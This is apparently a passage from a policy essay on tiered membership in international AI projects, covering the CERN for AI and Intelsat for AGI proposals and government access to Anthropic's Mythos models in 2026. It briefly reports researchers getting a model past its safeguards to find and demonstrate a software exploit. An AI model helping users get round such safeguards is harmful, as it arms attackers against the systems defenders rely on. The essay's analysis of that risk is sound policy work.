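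Partial voice works less well for a state that objects to its rank. In 1926 the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave Germany a permanent seat on its Council and offered Brazil and Spain "semi-permanent" ones, which depended on election by the other members. Brazil and Spain both found this unacceptable, and Brazil left for good, while Spain eventually changed its mind. India and Palestine have also asked for full membership after gaining a lesser status. West Germany wanted status too, but it accepted consultation, which gave it a permanent seat alongside Britain and above most of the other allies. A lower tier may therefore satisfy such a state if it offers some distinction of its own.

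A state with good outside options is harder to satisfy, but it should also get better terms. Japan's success at the World Bank is the clearest evidence of this. UNESCO's refusal to make concessions and India's long wait suggest otherwise, possibly because existing members prefer a weaker institution to a smaller share of its votes.

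## Membership tiers in proposals for shared AI projects

Several researchers have designed international AI projects in enough detail to show what benefits outside states might get instead of a vote. Most of these projects would build general-purpose AI, not only an AI advisor, but outside states would face the same questions about what they could use and who could withdraw their access.

### What the proposals offer

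The design closest to CERN's comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would cost €30 to €35 billion in its first three years. The founders would be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would have no vote and could take part only in lower-security work, such as non-sensitive basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would pay, though full members would pay substantially more, and both might have to meet standards on democracy and human rights.

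A board of political representatives from "countries participating" would govern the institution, which leaves open whether partial members could attend without a vote, as associates do at CERN. The board would also set the terms of membership, so partial members would depend on full members to improve them. Each applicant would have a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact. Keeping this champion might help a partial member, because the champion could raise its concerns at board meetings.

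Partial members would probably receive less as the AI improved. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the institution publish its models at first for anyone to use. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to qualified firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell only access to them. A state outside the full membership would have nearly everything in the first stage and be little more than a customer in the last. A superhuman AI advisor would almost certainly belong in the last stage.

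The philosopher Will MacAskill would offer outsiders more benefits but ask them to give up more. His plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is named after the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies and other states could buy a stake.

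A state that did not buy into the project could still be "in good standing" if it did not train frontier models (the most capable ones) without permission and did not attack members. It would get a small share of the project's equity and cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and it could trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

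The other proposals offer less to a state that wants a status between membership and exclusion. Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized powers to build AI together, mention "flexible participation models" ranging from founding members to research partners, but do not work out any tiers. The 2023 MAGIC proposal relied on inclusive membership instead of a lower tier, so a state would get the benefits by signing.

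| Proposal | Standing below full membership | What the state would get | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (2025) | Partial member | Lower-security research and products | Pay a reduced contribution and meet entry criteria |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Non-member in good standing | Restricted access, trade, a promise about sovereignty, equity | Train no frontier models without permission and attack no member |
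| Mid-sized powers' partnership (2025) | Research partner, not defined | Not specified | Not specified |
| MAGIC (2023) | None | Nothing unless it joins | Join, or face export controls on AI chips |

### The arithmetic of Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill says the details of the plan are almost certainly wrong and offers them for others to criticise. But they are specific enough to show that a share of equity would add little to an outside state's influence.

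| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All states in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include when to deploy a model, what constraints to build into it and whether a non-member is in good standing. The founders together hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass major decisions even if every other holder opposes them.

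Outsiders would matter slightly more if the founders disagreed. The eight smaller founders hold an average of about 1.9 per cent of the votes each. If one of average size opposed a decision, the other founders would have 65.1 per cent and would need some outside votes to pass it. But outsiders would have to cast about 31.5 of their 33 percentage points against the decision to defeat it, so support from a few outside governments would be enough.

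Selling equity to companies could further increase the United States' voting power. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the organisation counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass major decisions alone. The main text of the plan prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement.

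The plan divides half of the 10 per cent reserved for states in good standing equally among them and half by population. Suppose there were 150 such states with 5 billion people in total. A state of 50 million would get

5% ÷ 150 + 5% × (50 million ÷ 5 billion) = 0.033% + 0.05% ≈ 0.083%.

A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 per cent of the investment in the project. Twelve states of this size would have only 1 per cent between them. Their shares are also a grant, so they might not count as investment. If they did count, a state would need about 970 million people to qualify, and only India and China have that many. Buying a seat could cost more than $10 billion, which is 1 per cent of the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade.

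It is unclear whether the reserved equity carries votes, though the answer would make almost no difference to a state with 0.083 per cent. MacAskill ties votes to equity and explicitly denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that the reserved equity does carry them. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits for members, which suggests that non-members in good standing would not have it.

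The equity could still provide worthwhile income. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, the state of 50 million would receive about $830 million, or $17 per person. A state of 500,000 would receive about $340 million, or nearly $680 per person, because half of the reserve is divided without regard to population. Small states might be glad to accept this income instead of a vote they could not have used.

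Non-member states would have to give up their outside options to stay in good standing. They could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetical operations without the project's permission, and only members could buy frontier chips. MacAskill says this is partly to discourage outsiders from stealing the model or racing to build their own. Lipscy's argument about outside options implies, however, that members would have less reason to keep the terms generous once other states had abandoned their programmes. The founders could also vote a state out of good standing, and other states would have to rely on those that made the promise about sovereignty to keep it.

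The original Intelsat gives states some reason to accept poor terms at the start. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the first agreement limited all later members to 17 per cent combined. But that agreement also committed the members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. MacAskill's draft treaty has a similar clause, with a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. However, five years with AGI might make the United States powerful enough to ignore the other parties when they renegotiate, in a way that satellites did not.

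### Which governments got Claude Mythos

AI companies already practise a form of tiered access, and in 2026 several governments learned which tier they were in. In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 partners its Mythos Preview. The partners were mainly American and included government agencies and several banks, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could also try it.

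On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and a successful attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, named fourteen of the countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The list shows only where the organisations were based, so a country could appear on it because of one firm even if its government had no access.

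The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was on the list but still had to agree terms. A source told Agence Europe that the priority was a framework for secure access (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Heise reported that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The Next Web noted that nobody had yet settled whether ENISA would be a paying customer or get access through an arrangement between governments. The site also expected member states to want access for their own agencies, since with an EU seat they would rely on ENISA to share its findings.

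The EU had some leverage. While the EU was waiting for Mythos, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a rival model and began contacting member states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That may have encouraged Anthropic to make its own offer, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The American export order of 12 June added to the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version, 5.1.

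Britain had been in a much better position but lost some of its access. Its AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, the first time Anthropic had excluded it from pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing by 11 October. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) had described the institute's earlier access as "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps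 officials.

The United States government got far more. After the June order, Anthropic promised it expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic also promised company staff to work with government testers, computing power for their research, and prompt notice when someone finds a serious way around a safeguard (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 30 November, it opened the next version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector security teams in the United States (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

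Practical matters, such as which agencies could pass a security check quickly, probably explain part of this order of access. But Britain's institute had tested earlier models and was no less competent in September than in June. It lost its place despite its expertise, as Switzerland did at ITER.

### Published physics and private answers

CERN is a weak guide to what an associate would get from an AI advisor. CERN has to publish its results, but a consortium could keep its advisor's answers secret, even from a state with every right that CERN gives its associates.

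Many answers are also worth more when fewer people have them. A flaw in a rival's software is valuable to an attacker only until the rival learns of it and repairs it. The same is true of an estimate of what another government will concede in a negotiation. Members would therefore often lose something by publishing, whereas CERN's members lose very little, because the mass of a particle is just as useful when others know it.

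Access to the members' published answers would not be enough for outside states in any case. They would also need the right to ask the advisor their own questions. Physicists everywhere broadly want the same measurements, so one experiment can serve them all. But a government trying to save its wheat crop from a new fungus needs an answer about its own soils and seed, and the members' published answers may contain nothing close.

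Secrecy would also be harder to detect than at CERN. Everyone knows when the collider is running and roughly what it is being used to study, but a member could ask the AI advisor about an outside state's power grid without that state ever learning of the question or the answer. *Building CERN for AI* adopts CERN's tiers of membership but allows for more secrecy as models become more dangerous. This is a reasonable response to the danger, but it removes much of the openness that makes the lower tier tolerable at CERN.

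### Associate rights for an AI advisor

The rights that matter for associate members and observers would concern questions to the AI advisor, its answers, and the people who test it. Each right could be nearly worthless or quite valuable, depending on how the consortium wrote it.

| Right | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| A quota of questions | A number of questions a year to an older model | A share of computing time on the current model, with a deadline for urgent questions |
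| Sight of answers given to others | Whatever the members choose to publish | Publication by default after a set delay, with a count of what they hold back |
| Logs and test results | A yearly summary | Full test results, and an independent auditor who reads the logs |
| Posts in evaluation teams | An invitation for each model | Reserved posts before every release |
| A say on forbidden questions | A chance to comment on changes | A right to propose entries, and to block the removal of protections for its own territory |
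| Notice before suspension | Notice on the day | Reasons, a hearing and a vote, with a short exception for emergencies |

A quota measured in questions would serve associates poorly, because members could fill it with cheap questions and keep the expensive ones for themselves. Participants in Anthropic's programme paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, The Next Web reported. A token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word. At those prices, a routine question with 20,000 tokens of background and a 4,000-token answer would cost $1, so a million of them would cost $1 million. A hard scientific problem might take many thousands of times as much computing.

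A share of computing time would be safer. If the consortium reserved 10 per cent of the AI advisor's time for 20 associates, each would have half of 1 per cent, or about 44 hours of the whole system's time a year. An associate could use those hours for many simple questions or a few very difficult ones. The agreement should also specify that associates get the current model, or they could end up a version behind, as ENISA did.

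Associates might get worse answers than members even when both use the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model. A consortium could set a stricter guardrail threshold, α, for associates than for members, so that only members received some answers. This difference could be justified, but associates should at least know what the threshold is and when the guardrail has blocked an answer.

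Outside states can benefit from answers they never see. By early June, the first Mythos partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and many organisations in the second group maintain code that others around the world rely on. When a maintainer repairs a flaw in such code, a hospital in Ghana that uses the software becomes safer too, but until then the partners know about a weakness that the hospital does not. That could last a long time, because Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and repairing flaws the slowest part of the work. A consortium could agree to warn affected associates privately before publishing anything.

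Logs are harder to share than test results because the members' questions would reveal their worries and plans, and no defence ministry would let foreign diplomats read them. An independent auditor could read the logs instead and report how many questions the guardrail had blocked, by state and by subject. The auditor could also submit the same question through a member's account and an associate's, then compare the answers. Similarly, the institution Petropoulos and colleagues propose would have an independent board that carries out internal audits and publishes parts of them.

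Associates would have their own reason to care about logs, because the consortium would hold theirs. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. It has also promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. Both measures are sensible for security, but a finance ministry asking whether its banks could survive a devaluation would not want the members to read the question, and might decide not to ask. Associates would need limits on who could read their questions and for how long.

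An outside state might learn more from posts on evaluation teams than from any seat. Evaluators see a model before release, learn where it fails and can tell their government whether to trust it. Anthropic reported that the UK institute was among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Yet the institute had no reserved place and depended on an invitation for each new model. A consortium could let each group of associates nominate two evaluators, subject to a security check, and require members to give reasons for any refusal.

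A say in which questions are forbidden would matter most to states that feared attack. Members could turn a promise like MacAskill's into an entry on the list of harms, so that the guardrail blocked answers that would help anyone sabotage an associate's water supply. Associates could propose such entries. In the strongest version, they would also have a narrow veto, because members could not remove an entry without the consent of the state it protected. Members would want exceptions for war. Because members' officials would run the guardrail, associates could not easily rely on this right without the auditor.

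A consortium could require 90 days' notice and a two-thirds vote before it suspended an associate, but let its director cut off access for up to 14 days in an emergency. A hospital service or flood warning system that used the AI advisor would have time to find a substitute. The requirement would burden members little, since they could still remove a state they no longer trusted. Notice would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic received the American order at 5:21 in the afternoon and had to apply it at once, even to its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

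### The security case and the outsiders' reply

Members would have serious reasons to limit all of these rights. An answer that helps one government repair its systems can help another attack them, and the AI advisor cannot always distinguish a defender from an attacker. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to users who try to trick it past its safeguards. Each additional state would increase the number of people who could try to do this.

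Leaks would also become more likely with every state that joined. Suppose each state with access to the most sensitive answers had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of leaking an important one. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18 per cent with 10 states (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64 per cent with 50. The 2 per cent is invented and real risks would vary greatly, but the overall risk would rise with membership for almost any plausible figure.

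Even a temporary restriction can be useful. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Giving Mythos first to the maintainers of important software gave them a chance to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. A wider release would have helped more defenders but might also have given some attackers these capabilities sooner.

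Outside states could accept much of this and still object to how members applied it. A restriction based on danger would depend on what users wanted to do and how well they protected the system. In June, access depended on nationality instead, and foreign partners with similar defensive aims had to wait. ENISA has stressed that defenders need speed because the most capable models keep changing, and a three-month delay is long when attackers may catch up in six months.

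The reason for the June order also looked weaker after Anthropic tested other models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it wanted its product back on sale, and the government may have had other information. But an outside state that lost access on such grounds would have had no way to check whether they were sound.

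Outsiders worry more about the dependence that Abecassis and colleagues describe. Government services would be especially exposed, because citizens cannot switch to another tax office or public hospital system if theirs stops working. A member could cite security while holding back the best capabilities or cutting off the service for reasons of its own, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the security concern was real.

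The European Commission is trying to reduce this dependence without building a rival to Mythos. Techzine reports that the Commission is working with ENISA on a European scheme for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If outsiders could offer members a secure place to run tests, this would weaken one of the main practical arguments for excluding outsiders, but not the argument that some of them are potential enemies.

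The security case is strong against giving associates the model itself, the members' logs or unrestricted answers about weapons, but much weaker against giving them test results with the dangerous details removed, a published list of forbidden subjects or 90 days' notice. In disputed cases, someone both sides trusted would need to examine the evidence. Researchers from the US Commerce Department tested Fable 5's new safeguards before it returned, and a consortium could include experts from associate states in a similar review.
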